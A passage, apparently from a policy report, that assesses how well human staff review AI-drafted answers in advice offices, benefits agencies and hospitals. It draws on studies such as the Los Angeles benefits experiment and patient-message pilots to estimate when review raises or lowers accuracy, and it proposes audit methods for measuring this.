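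An advice office can tell much about the stakes of a question from its topic. Questions about eviction, immigration status or an appeal deadline could always go to a supervisor, because mistakes there are serious and hard to undo. The pilot showed some signs of complexity to look for, as Caddy did worse on vague or incomplete questions and its two sources did not always cover specialised welfare and debt cases. Software could pick out some of these, for instance when the search finds no closely matching passage or finds two that conflict, but it could not rely on the tone of the draft.

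The case of the woman whose boyfriend is moving in would probably not reach a supervisor. Her question looks simple and the draft is correct, but there may be savings that nobody has mentioned. A trainee who doesn't know that savings matter will rate the question low-risk. A fixed rule that sends every change of household to a supervisor would be safer than the trainee's judgement, although supervisors would then read many harmless drafts. Checking the random 5% in the table would take only 90 minutes and would gradually show which topics the rule gets wrong.

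Citizens Advice has considered alternatives to having a supervisor approve every answer. One is to let experienced advisers approve Caddy's answers themselves, which would be close to the French arrangement. For immigration questions, these advisers would presumably need to be qualified under the accreditation rules. Another is a bank of vetted, "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without further review. Each answer would have been carefully checked once, but the rules change, and an answer that is correct for one question can be wrong for a slightly different one. Somebody would have to withdraw outdated answers, and the software would have to distinguish, for example, a question from a woman whose boyfriend is moving in from one from a woman with a lodger.

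Whoever reviews the remaining questions needs effective authority, which an approve button alone does not provide. In *Seeing the System*, a 2026 study of Caddy, Macleod and Austin argue that this authority requires access to the sources and their dates, and a record of what the reviewer saw and did. Austin works at both the Greater Manchester group and a university, so their view is partly an insider's.

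### From every answer to "when needed"

The rule that a supervisor approves every response seems to have loosened since the trial. In early descriptions, supervisors review them all. By September 2026, i.AI's web page described Caddy as sending responses for human checks "when needed", without explaining who or what decides that. This could be careless wording, but Macleod and Austin also write that supervisors "review exceptions" while advisers authorise outputs, which suggests that responses are already being sorted in some way.

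Caddy has spread more slowly than planned. In March 2025 Pearson expected a national rollout that year. According to the i.AI page, over 40 of about 250 local offices use Caddy and more than 70 are on a waiting list. The page also gives a 90% approval rating from advisers, but this measures how much they like the tool and isn't comparable to the 80% of drafts that supervisors passed.

The same Greater Manchester group also has a chatbot, Sparky, which answers the public's general energy questions directly at any hour and escalates complex queries from vulnerable people to an adviser. By contrast, one of Caddy's founding principles was that clients must always speak to a human. The nomination text in Citizens Advice's *Conference Awards Shortlist 2025* (2025) mentions work with the national organisation on a "client facing Caddy" and an offer to 15 other offices to try Sparky. It calls the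 escalation intelligent but gives no figures on how often Sparky recognises a vulnerable person from what they type.

Varotsis also announced that i.AI would pilot Caddy in a range of government departments within weeks. The outcome of those pilots is unclear. The i.AI page lists only Citizens Advice as a partner and includes no results from departments.

The Department for Education has since tested a similar idea with a different tool. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE*, a 2026 account by the digital agency dxw, describes a three-month experiment in a central team of experts who answer questions from generalist officers in the regions. The questions come from officials rather than citizens, but as with the supervisors at Citizens Advice, a few people who know the rules spend much of their day answering others. The experiment used two AI assistants built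 in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Officers first commented on the assistants' answers to old queries, then used an improved version on incoming queries for two weeks and kept diaries.

The account gives no accuracy rate or estimate of time saved. It mainly sets out five conditions under which such an assistant is likely to help. The documentation should contain the answers, be extensive, and keep to one subject. The questions should take people some time to answer without help. The users should know enough to recognise an inaccurate answer, a condition that many of the trainees for whom Citizens Advice built Caddy do not meet.

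The assistants could not handle questions that depended on local circumstances, but they helped experts who knew those circumstances find the relevant parts of the national guidance. This arrangement needs no second reader, because the expert who receives the draft is already qualified to judge it. However, it saves only the time the expert would have spent searching, and every question still has to wait for an expert.

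## Los Angeles: an experiment with right and wrong AI suggestions

Review before sending depends on agents who can tell a good draft from a bad one. Gosciak and colleagues tested this ability in a randomised experiment with 125 advisers from nonprofit organisations in the Los Angeles area. They chose in advance which AI suggestions would be wrong, so they could measure advisers' responses to right and wrong suggestions separately. The two resulting rates, which are missing from the published results of the French and Caddy trials, can be used to calculate when human review raises or lowers accuracy.

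### Forty-five questions and a scripted chatbot

The researchers based the questions on the errors that American food-benefit offices made most often between 2017 and 2022, such as ignoring income that a household had reported. They identified these errors from regular audits of a sample of cases. GPT-4 drafted the questions, experts who had worked as auditors for two states revised them, and at least two of these experts confirmed each answer. This produced 770 multiple-choice questions with four or five options each, of which the experiment used 89.

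Each question came with a card giving the client's age, gender, citizenship, disability status and employment. In one question, the client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. An older client on Social Security can deduct it, but a younger one without a disability cannot. Only four of the 45 questions each adviser answered had two versions like this, with different correct answers.

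The advisers, who had about four years' experience on average, took the test online between May and July 2025. The researchers asked them not to use Google, chatbots or other outside help. A control group of 31 saw only the card and the question. The other 94 also saw a suggestion with every question. The suggestion appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it.

The chatbot's replies were scripted. The researchers collected many replies from two of OpenAI's GPT-4o models and, with the experts, chose the most helpful correct reply to each question. For 35 questions, they also chose the most plausible incorrect reply. By replacing correct replies with incorrect ones, they could set the chatbot's accuracy for each adviser anywhere from 53% (24 of 45 correct) to 100%.

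### Better than alone, worse than the chatbot

| Suggestions | Advisers | Average accuracy of the suggestions | Advisers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49.0% |
| Low quality (53–73% right) | 26 | 63% | 57.1% |
| Medium quality (80–93%) | 17 | 87% | 73.2% |
| High quality (96–100%) | 51 | 98% | 76.3% |

The third column is calculated from the number of advisers at each level of accuracy. Even poor suggestions helped a little, and the average gain was 21 percentage points. Yet all three groups were less accurate than the suggestions they saw. In the high-quality group, an adviser who copied every suggestion would have scored 98% on average, but the group averaged 76%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". In their interpretation, advisers start to lag behind the chatbot when its accuracy reaches about 80%, and the gap becomes pronounced above 90%.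 It is widest on hard questions, where advisers answered only 65% correctly even when all the suggestions were right.

The average gain partly reflects the design, because more than half of the advisers with suggestions had a nearly perfect chatbot. This matters for a claim about the real chatbot that inspired the experiment, which the American company Nava built for benefit advisers. Chen, Esposito and colleagues estimate in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that Nava's chatbot improves advisers' accuracy by 40% on average. That is presumably a relative gain, since the unrounded gain of 21.4 points is 44% of 49. The estimate also rests on scripted suggestions, not on the replies advisers got from the chatbot in its separate 14-week pilot.

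The suggestions did not save time. The median time per question was 37 seconds with them and 38 without. Advisers with suggestions reported slightly less mental effort, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The advisers also could not tell how accurate their chatbot was. On average they thought 76% of its suggestions had been right, but 86% had been. The correlation between advisers' estimates and the accuracy of the suggestions they had each seen was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With a sample this small, the true value could be as high as about 0.24, which is still weak. The best predictor of whether advisers would follow the next suggestion was how often they had followed earlier ones. Agents' opinions of a tool, such as the 75% approval in France, are therefore poor evidence of its accuracy.

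### The same pattern in Colorado

A trial with real drafting gave similar results on time and on opinions. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, worked with eight adjudicators at Colorado's unemployment insurance office. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator writes follow-up questions to both. In the trial, the adjudicators wrote these questions for past claims, from scratch in some weeks and by editing an AI draft in others.

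The drafts saved an average of four seconds per claim, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adjudicators said that on complex claims, editing the draft took as much time as it had saved. The office's quality reviewers, who did not know which questions had involved AI, had no clear preference for either kind. Still, all eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and half believed it saved time.

Magesh and colleagues also compared the AI's unedited drafts with the office's original questions. Reviewers preferred the AI's version in 54% of comparisons and the original in 31%. But they also preferred the questions from adjudicators who worked without AI in the trial to the original ones, by 56% to 26%, so the AI's lead over the original questions is not enough reason to buy the tool. Perhaps these adjudicators were unusually skilled, had less time pressure than usual, or took more care because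 researchers were watching. The same doubt applies to before-and-after figures such as the French fall from 19 days to 3.

The exception was two adjudicators who said the tool often showed them topics they would have missed. Reviewers clearly preferred the questions these two wrote with AI. Without AI, the two had done weaker work than their colleagues, so the tool may help less proficient staff most.

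### Wrong suggestions on easy questions

The fairest measure of a suggestion's effect in Los Angeles comes from the 35 questions that had both a right and a wrong suggestion. Without suggestions, advisers answered 38% of these questions correctly. A right suggestion raised this to 72.9%, and a wrong one lowered it to 18.5%, which is worse than guessing.

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, from 75% without a suggestion to 29.7%. (Gosciak and colleagues describe this as a fall of about two thirds, but it is 60%.) Many of these advisers would have answered correctly on their own, and they were free to overrule the suggestion. On hard questions, accuracy was 22.4% without a suggestion, 13.2% with a wrong one and 67.7% with a right one.

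The four questions that depended on the client's circumstances are a useful test of the French argument that agents notice what matters in an individual case. Advisers answered only 33% of them correctly without suggestions, 68% with a correct suggestion and 7% with a wrong one. Having the relevant fact on the card therefore did not protect them from a suggestion that was inconsistent with it. But four questions are very few, and unlike an agent on the telephone, the advisers could not ask the client for details.

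### When review raises accuracy

Measured rates can now replace the invented ones (40% repaired, 5% spoiled) in the break-even sum. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *a* the chance that the agent's final answer is right after a right suggestion, and *b* the chance that it is right after a wrong one. With review, the share of correct answers is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

With direct answering, the share is simply *p*, so review comes out ahead only if agents repair more answers than they spoil:

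(1 − *p*)*b* > *p*(1 − *a*), which rearranges to *p* < *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*).

For the 35 questions, *a* is 0.729 and *b* is 0.185, so the threshold is 0.185/0.456, or about 41%. Review by these advisers would raise accuracy only if the AI were wrong more often than right.

Agents working alone are a third option. If *c* is their baseline accuracy, review is more accurate than they are when *p* is above (*c* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

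| Questions | Baseline *c* | *a* | *b* | Review beats direct answering if *p* is below | Review beats agents alone if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 41% | 36% |
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 67% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 52% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 29% | 17% |

Review is the best of the three arrangements only when *p* lies between the values in the last two columns. For all 35 questions together, that range is 36% to 41%. For easy and medium questions there is no such range, so whatever the AI's accuracy, either the agents alone or the AI alone would do better than the two combined.

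Nava's chatbot answered 85% of the experiment's questions correctly. If it drafted answers to 1,000 questions and the advisers treated them as they treated the 35, they would keep 620 of the 850 correct drafts and make the other 230 wrong. They would correct 28 of the 150 wrong drafts. About 650 people would get a correct answer, compared with 850 if the drafts were sent without review and 380 if the advisers worked alone.

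The formula also explains most of the plateau. Over all 89 questions *a* was 78.7%, and with that value the formula predicts scores of 56%, 71% and 77% for the three groups with suggestions, close to the actual 57%, 73% and 76%. The relationship is linear, with advisers gaining about 6 points for every 10 that the AI gains, so they fall further behind as the AI improves, even if their behaviour does not change. The medium group had only 17 advisers, too few to tell whether accuracy levels off more than the formula predicts.

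### How far the threshold could move

The 41% threshold probably doesn't apply to real offices, because several features of the experiment affect *a* and *b*. If it did, it would count heavily against review before sending.

Inattention is not the main reason the threshold is so low. More than a third of the advisers failed a question designed to catch careless readers, but the threshold is still only 43% among those who passed. The choice of questions also makes a modest difference, because the 35 were harder than average. Using the value of *a* for all 89 raises the threshold to 46%.

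The experts chose the most plausible wrong suggestions they could find. Agents would catch cruder errors more often, which would raise *b*. But most of the wrong suggestions, 432 of 583, went to advisers whose chatbot was wrong at least a quarter of the time. An agent whose tool is wrong in only one of fifty drafts may stop looking for errors, and *b* would then be lower than in the experiment.

A bigger difference is that the advisers could not look anything up. An agent with the county manual open should spoil fewer right drafts and correct more wrong ones. If *a* rose to 95% and *b* to 60%, for instance, the threshold would be 92%, and review would improve on most chatbots. These rates are invented and assume that the agent opens the manual. Looking up a rule takes much longer than the 37 seconds the advisers spent on a question.

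The multiple-choice format can distort *b* in both directions. It makes *b* look too high because an adviser who rejected a wrong suggestion could still guess among three or four remaining options, while an agent writing a letter has no list to guess from. On the other hand, an unsure agent can promise to call back, which turns a possible error into a delay. Free text is also harder for the AI. When the researchers removed the answer options, the accuracy of Nava's chatbot fell from 85% to 76%, often because its responses focused on minor points that did not answer the question.

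The format probably exaggerates under-reliance as well. Every adviser had to pick an option, whereas an agent reviewing a draft before sending finds it already in the reply box and can simply leave it alone. Agents therefore seem unlikely to replace 27% of right drafts with something wrong. But the same convenience makes them more likely to leave wrong drafts uncorrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If agents kept 97% of right drafts but repaired only 10% of wrong ones, the threshold would be 77%. Such agents would change few drafts, right or wrong, so their review would have little effect.

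Finally, the calculation gives every error the same weight. An agent might miss a clumsy sentence about opening hours but stop a reply that would cause someone to miss an appeal deadline. In the example with 1,000 drafts, agents spoil 230 answers and repair 28, so review would still be worthwhile if the errors they catch are more than eight times as harmful as those they introduce. That is possible if agents know which mistakes do serious harm. The experiment did not measure harm, so it cannot show whether these advisers caught the worst errors.

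Specialists could also review answers, instead of advisers who cover a dozen or more programmes. The supervisors at Citizens Advice presumably know the rules better, and a specialist's *a* and *b* could both be much higher. Hard questions need a specialist, since the generalist advisers in Los Angeles corrected only 13% of the wrong suggestions on them. The 49% baseline comes from deliberately difficult questions, whereas auditors in Canada have measured agents' accuracy in a real tax service.

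Whatever the true rates are, the more accurate the AI is, the smaller the share of right drafts a reviewer can spoil before review adds more errors than it removes. If the AI is right 90% of the time, there are nine right drafts for every wrong one, so a reviewer who repairs 60% of the wrong drafts reaches that limit by spoiling just under 7% of the right ones. At 98% accuracy, the limit is about 1.2%.

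### Warnings and confidence scores

Trying to reduce over-reliance by making agents more suspicious also affects how they treat right drafts. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a warning that makes agents spoil an extra 1% of right drafts must also make them correct an extra 9% of wrong drafts to keep overall accuracy the same. Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier research found little evidence that warnings work, and that warnings may reduce trust in accurate suggestions.

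A confidence score could do better in principle, because it shows the agent which drafts to doubt. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested labels, percentages and notes about sources on 5,151 people who read chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The indicators had small effects on how accurate people thought the answers were. The paper also cites a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

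Interviewees also disagreed about what confidence means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right. One woman thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". An agent who reasons like this will check a wrong draft with a high confidence score less carefully than one without a score. Gosciak and colleagues point out that scores also fail when people and the AI make the same mistakes.

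### Citations

Gosciak and colleagues are more hopeful about quoting the rule word for word. Nava's actual chatbot shows such quotations, unlike the scripted one. The researchers are studying whether citations improve advisers' accuracy, but have apparently not published results yet.

A citation probably helps more when it leaves the reader less work. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated statements that a chatbot had made about a dataset, and the citation panel highlighted the inconsistency when a statement was wrong. A link to a manual of several hundred pages does not highlight inconsistencies for an agent.

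Citations that merely look relevant may mislead even experts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI answer with passages from its sources and let them revise their own answers. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no passage supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so other differences between the cases may explain part of the gap. Something similar could happen in a benefits office if a draft on cash gifts quoted the manual's first paragraph but missed the condition in the second.

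Citations can also misrepresent their sources. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found that 30.6% of the citations in answers from AI systems that search the web distorted the source. A system that searches only approved manuals avoids unsuitable websites, but it can still misstate what a manual says.

How the evidence appears on the screen seems to matter a good deal. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking AI answers against a document: the full text, a few passages selected by a search tool, and an AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the full text, and about as well. They were also fast with the AI explanation, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes, especially when the answers were long. An agent checking a draft should therefore see the rule itself, with enough surrounding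 text to reveal any exceptions, rather than a second AI's assurance that the draft is correct.

### Answering before seeing the suggestion

Another remedy is to make agents commit to an answer before they see the AI's draft. The physicians did this, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answer. According to the published counts, their final answer was right in 90% of the cases where the AI was right and in 34% of those where it was wrong. By the same calculation as for Los Angeles, review at these rates improves answers only if the AI's accuracy is below 76%, a far higher threshold than the 41% for Los Angeles. But the AI was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the physicians' review would have made its answers worse on average.

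*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports the same pattern with an older model, GPT-3.5. People answered first and then discussed the question with the model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more accurate than the model after the discussion.

Neither result shows how much the order itself helps. The study by Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer straight away, and its physicians had different training and saw different evidence on their screens than the Los Angeles advisers.

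But answering first also reveals disagreements before the agent can give in to the AI. An office could send the answer when the agent and the AI agree and escalate the question when they differ. In the physicians' study, the physician and the AI were both right at first in 473 cases, and exactly one of them was right in 219. If a specialist had settled every disagreement correctly, at least 94% of the final answers would have been right, a higher share than either the physicians or the AI achieved. The specialist would have had to read between 30% and 36% of the cases, depending on how often the two gave different wrong answers. A supervisor at Citizens Advice who read only such disagreements would have far fewer drafts to approve, but the trainee would first have to answer every question unaided while the client waited on hold.

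## How often staff use, edit or overrule AI suggestions in daily work

The advisers in the Los Angeles experiment saw a suggestion with every question, whether they wanted one or not. In daily work, staff can also ignore the tool. Records of daily use show whether staff used the tool and what they did with its suggestions, but rarely include the correct answer, so it is harder to tell whether staff made the right choice.

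### Los Angeles: one question a week

Nava tested its chatbot with 61 advisers at six organisations in Los Angeles County over 14 weeks. The chatbot was part of Benefit Navigator, a web tool that helps advisers find benefits and tax credits for their clients. According to Chen and colleagues, about 65% of the advisers with access used it, entering an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use declined over time and varied between offices. Offices that had brief contact with many clients used the chatbot more than those that worked with the same clients for months.

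The headline 40% relative gain in accuracy comes from the experiment, not this pilot, although *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's short summary of the evaluation, attributes it to both. The pilot's published findings cover use, satisfaction, workload and readability.

The gain in daily work was probably much smaller, because advisers asked the chatbot so rarely. If an adviser puts one of 20 weekly benefit questions to the chatbot, and the chance of answering it correctly rises by 21 percentage points, as in the experiment, accuracy over all 20 rises by about one percentage point. The effect would be somewhat larger if advisers saved the chatbot for their hardest questions, where suggestions helped most in the experiment.

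Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) lists reasons why advisers did not use the chatbot. Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot that the tool existed. Others preferred official websites, feared that the chatbot's rules were out of date, or needed local information it lacked, such as nearby shelters. Some felt they already knew the answer, which is worrying because advisers in the experiment got half of the questions wrong without the chatbot, though the questions were hard. If advisers are confident in a wrong answer and never open the chatbot, the mistake does not appear in its logs.

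Advisers who did ask the chatbot would still have needed to simplify its answers for many clients, because it wrote at a US tenth- to twelfth-grade level, above the recommended eighth grade.

### Draft replies to patients

Hospitals have much fuller records of staff accepting, editing and discarding drafts. A patient writes to the clinic through an online portal, and the software uses the message and parts of the medical record to draft a reply. A doctor or nurse then starts from the draft or from an empty page. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such tools, all American, seven of them in live systems. In three of these pilots, staff used the drafts 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the time. In one, they sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

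Results vary more in later studies. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, analysed the logs of 75 staff at a New York health system. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 doctors at a Dutch hospital who sent 919 replies. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, gave nine eye surgeons in India common questions about cataract surgery, outside their normal work.

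| Setting | Replies that began from the draft | Seconds with the draft | Seconds without |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, live | 19.4% | 331 | 355 |
| Netherlands, live | 58% | 153 | 157 |
| India, test | All, by design | 28 | 52 |

The times are medians for New York and the Netherlands and averages for India. The Dutch figure of 153 seconds covers only replies that kept at least a tenth of the draft's wording, and its difference from 157 seconds could easily be due to chance.

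The 24 seconds saved in New York, reported in NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, may not be a net saving. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. If the 19.4% rate of use covers only the messages that were answered, staff used about 4 of every 100 drafts. That saves about a minute and a half in total, which staff lose if they spend one second on each of the other 96 drafts. Reading a draft properly takes far longer than a second. The researchers estimate that it adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. They suggest producing drafts only for the kinds of message where staff are likely to want one.

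In the Dutch hospital, doctors who kept a substantial part of the draft spent less time writing than those who began with an empty page (74 seconds against 88), but more time reading before they started (53 seconds against 34). Doctors started from the draft in 58% of replies, but in more than half of those they kept less than a tenth of its wording, so only about a quarter of all replies drew substantially on the AI. Use also varied widely by specialty, with neurologists starting from the draft in 95% of their replies and oncologists in 21%.

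In one Dutch example of the changes doctors made, the AI draft confirmed that norovirus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised the patient to send the sample after that. The doctor sympathised, recommended waiting four weeks, and explained what further tests might follow a high result.

AI drafts are particularly weak where the right reply is a question. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves, and found that the models struggled to ask patients for missing information. A benefits office would have the same trouble with the question about the $400 gift. The urgent-care journal JUCM reports the paper's estimate that the best models would cut expected editing by only 25–26%. But this method counts every difference from the clinician's text as editing, even though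 a different reply may be just as good.

### Few edits and many missed errors

The Indian surgeons changed only 34 of 144 drafts (23.6%). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that staff in the live pilots, by contrast, almost always had to edit the drafts before sending them. The difference is probably due to the type of question. The answer to whether a patient may swim after cataract surgery is roughly the same for everyone, while the answer to a real message often depends on the patient's history.

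The drafts seem to have improved the surgeons' answers. Colleagues who did not know how each answer had come about rated the edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than answers written from scratch. (The latter averaged only 90 characters, against 335 for the edited drafts, so the colleagues may partly have rewarded length.)

Yet the surgeons also let through advice they would not have given. One draft told patients that they could wash their hair after a week. A surgeon who normally says two weeks left it unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues treat this as automation bias. Another surgeon pointed out that a hospital might welcome it, because every patient would then hear the same thing. Public bodies have even more reason to want uniform answers, provided those answers are correct.

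A simulated inbox tested what happens when it isn't. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the study, in which 20 American primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts. The researchers had put serious errors into four of them:

- a misspelt medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot
- a child with a dangerous complication of diabetes, whose symptoms the draft put down to a stomach bug

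At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least 20% edited it but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed its drafts were safe.

Review can work much better than this. According to *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a doctor who checks a dictated note already knows what it should say. *For the record* also warns that omissions are especially hard to notice, because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. Only five of the 20 doctors caught the error about the child.

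Some of this evidence applies to public offices. Like doctors, agents must read a draft before deciding whether to use it, so they can lose the time they save on typing. There is also little reason to expect agents to notice more errors than doctors do, since most agents have less training. But the answer to a benefits question is more often in a manual, whereas a doctor may have to judge symptoms at a distance. Most of the live studies also used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models write better drafts, which staff will presumably use more often and edit less. Errors will then be rarer, but according to the simulated inbox study, people may become less watchful when most drafts are fine.

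### Polish counsellors and the computed profile

In an older example, staff at Poland's job centres could overrule software but almost never did. From 2014, the software sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. It used 24 pieces of information, some of them from an interview in which a counsellor matched the person's replies to fixed options. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options. Job centres offered little to people in the third profile, which was for those with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. According to the German research institute HIIG, this profile covered 33% of the unemployed.

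This case is less similar to drafted answers than the patient messages are, because the counsellors were given a classification and could not look up the correct profile in a manual. It is still a clear example of staff having formal authority but little effective authority.

Early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that counsellors changed the computed profile in just under 1 in 100 cases. They mostly lacked the time to consider individual cases in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision, because after changing a profile they could no longer blame the computer for a mistake.

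Counsellors rarely overrode the profiling, but in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called it useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The override rate may also have missed some resistance. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff in some places adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person. If a counsellor did this by choosing a different option during the interview, the computer would produce the desired profile and the statistics would show no override.

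*How context matters* (2025), a later study of the same system, argues that research on oversight has focused too much on the limits of human attention. It identifies four kinds of influence on frontline staff: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The counsellors' explanations fit this argument. Training them to recognise bad profiles would have achieved little while they had no time to apply it and good reason to fear their supervisors.

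Other institutions stopped the profiling. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to the third profile. The Human Rights Commissioner referred the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified by law which data the system could use. The government then decided to abolish the profiling by December 2019.

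### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

The Polish episode fits an argument by Ben Green (2021), who wrote the survey of 41 oversight policies discussed earlier. He argues that people generally cannot do what such policies expect of them. Requiring human oversight therefore makes a flawed tool look safe without making it safe, which helps an agency introduce a tool it should perhaps have rejected. If the tool then causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who approved the output.

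Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before introducing the tool. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the tool only with approval.

Drafted answers are easier to check than the predictions on which much of Green's evidence rests, but this helps only if people check them. In the simulated inbox, at least 65% of the doctors missed the outdated vaccination advice, even though a doctor can look up current guidance about as easily as an agent can look up a benefit rule.

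A second reply is that oversight fails because of workload and management, which an agency can improve. *How context matters* supports this, and Green himself mentions tight schedules and large caseloads in a 2025 comment to the Financial Times, quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). But an agency that relies on this reply should be able to show that its reviewers have enough time and catch errors, which is most of what Green asks for.

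Defenders of review also argue that someone has to be responsible. Sharma and colleagues consider doctors' review indispensable partly because the law holds licensed practitioners, not AI systems, accountable. The French guide for agents holds whoever sends a text responsible for it. Green objects that naming a responsible person does not give that person the means to prevent mistakes.

The public approval process Green proposes makes sense for a system that sorts a country's unemployed, but seems excessive for a tool that drafts replies about opening hours. And if an office already uses a flawed drafting tool, removing the reviewer would only let more of its errors reach citizens. His argument is more convincing against using review as a reason to adopt a tool than against keeping review as an additional safeguard.

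### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also check some people's cases more critically than others. In experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside evidence that contradicted it. They were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The researchers therefore found no automation bias, which they define as extra deference to a machine. Participants could still have followed wrong predictions from both sources.

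In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of low performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. The results were much the same whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person, so replacing the algorithm with an expert would not have removed the bias.

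In a third study, this time with officials, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again found no automation bias, but they also found no selective adherence. They suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, though officials may also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways, or have guessed what the study was about. People often cite this work as evidence about officials, even though the results for officials differed from the earlier ones.

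There is a risk that staff will check drafted answers selectively, depending on what they think of the citizen. Suppose two people ask why their benefit has stopped, and both drafts wrongly say that they no longer qualify. An agent who sympathises with the first person may open the manual and find the mistake, then approve the second person's draft because it fits what he already thinks of people like her. The office's overall edit rate would look normal and so would not reveal the problem.

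### What lies behind an edit rate

A low edit rate, like the approval rate for Caddy's drafts, can mean excellent software or careless reviewers. The rate is also hard to interpret because agents edit correct drafts, and edit wrong ones without correcting the errors. Sharma and colleagues counted 142 changes in the Indian study's two conditions with AI drafts. Only 27 corrected wrong or ambiguous content, while 63 removed unnecessary detail. A public body that stores its drafts can sort changes the same way, and will learn more from that than from the edit rate alone.

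A public authority also needs to know about the errors that nobody changed. Planting errors in drafts shows how many wrong drafts agents catch. Blind expert re-checks of sent replies, which the Caddy trial also lacked, show how many wrong answers reach citizens. Together, the two measurements can show how good the drafts were.

Suppose agents in a benefits office edit 100 of every 1,000 drafts. They correct 40% of the errors planted as a test, and experts find that 60 of every 1,000 sent replies are wrong. If agents also miss 60% of the drafts with real errors, then 100 of the 1,000 drafts were wrong to begin with, and agents corrected 40 of them. The other 60 edits changed the wording, added something useful or failed to fix the mistake. A manager who looked only at the edit rate might have concluded that all 100 edits corrected errors.

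The calculation assumes that agents do not introduce mistakes and that planted errors are about as hard to notice as real ones. Experts can check the first assumption by comparing wrong replies with the stored drafts. The second depends on how the office designs the test. The planted errors should include omissions, such as a draft that leaves out the question of whether a gift will be repeated, and should be rare enough that agents do not start looking for them. The office should plant them in replies to invented questions or block the messages before they reach citizens. To test for selective checking, it can attach the same faulty draft to questions from people with different names and see whether agents catch the error equally often.

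Asking staff how carefully they check AI suggestions is easier but less reliable. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 survey of health professionals, found that respondents said they checked 70% of AI outputs line by line on average, and that those who trusted the AI more reported checking less. People may well overstate their diligence in such a survey. Reading times from the software's logs are harder to exaggerate. An agent who approves a full page after three seconds has not read it, but a longer time doesn't prove that the agent was reading, since they may have been on the phone.

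The tests do not have to be large, but they need more than a handful of planted errors. If agents catch 8 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. If they catch 40 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 30% to 50%. An office with ten agents could reach 100 planted errors in five months by giving each agent two faulty drafts a month.

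## Canada: an audit of tax answers from staff and from chatbots

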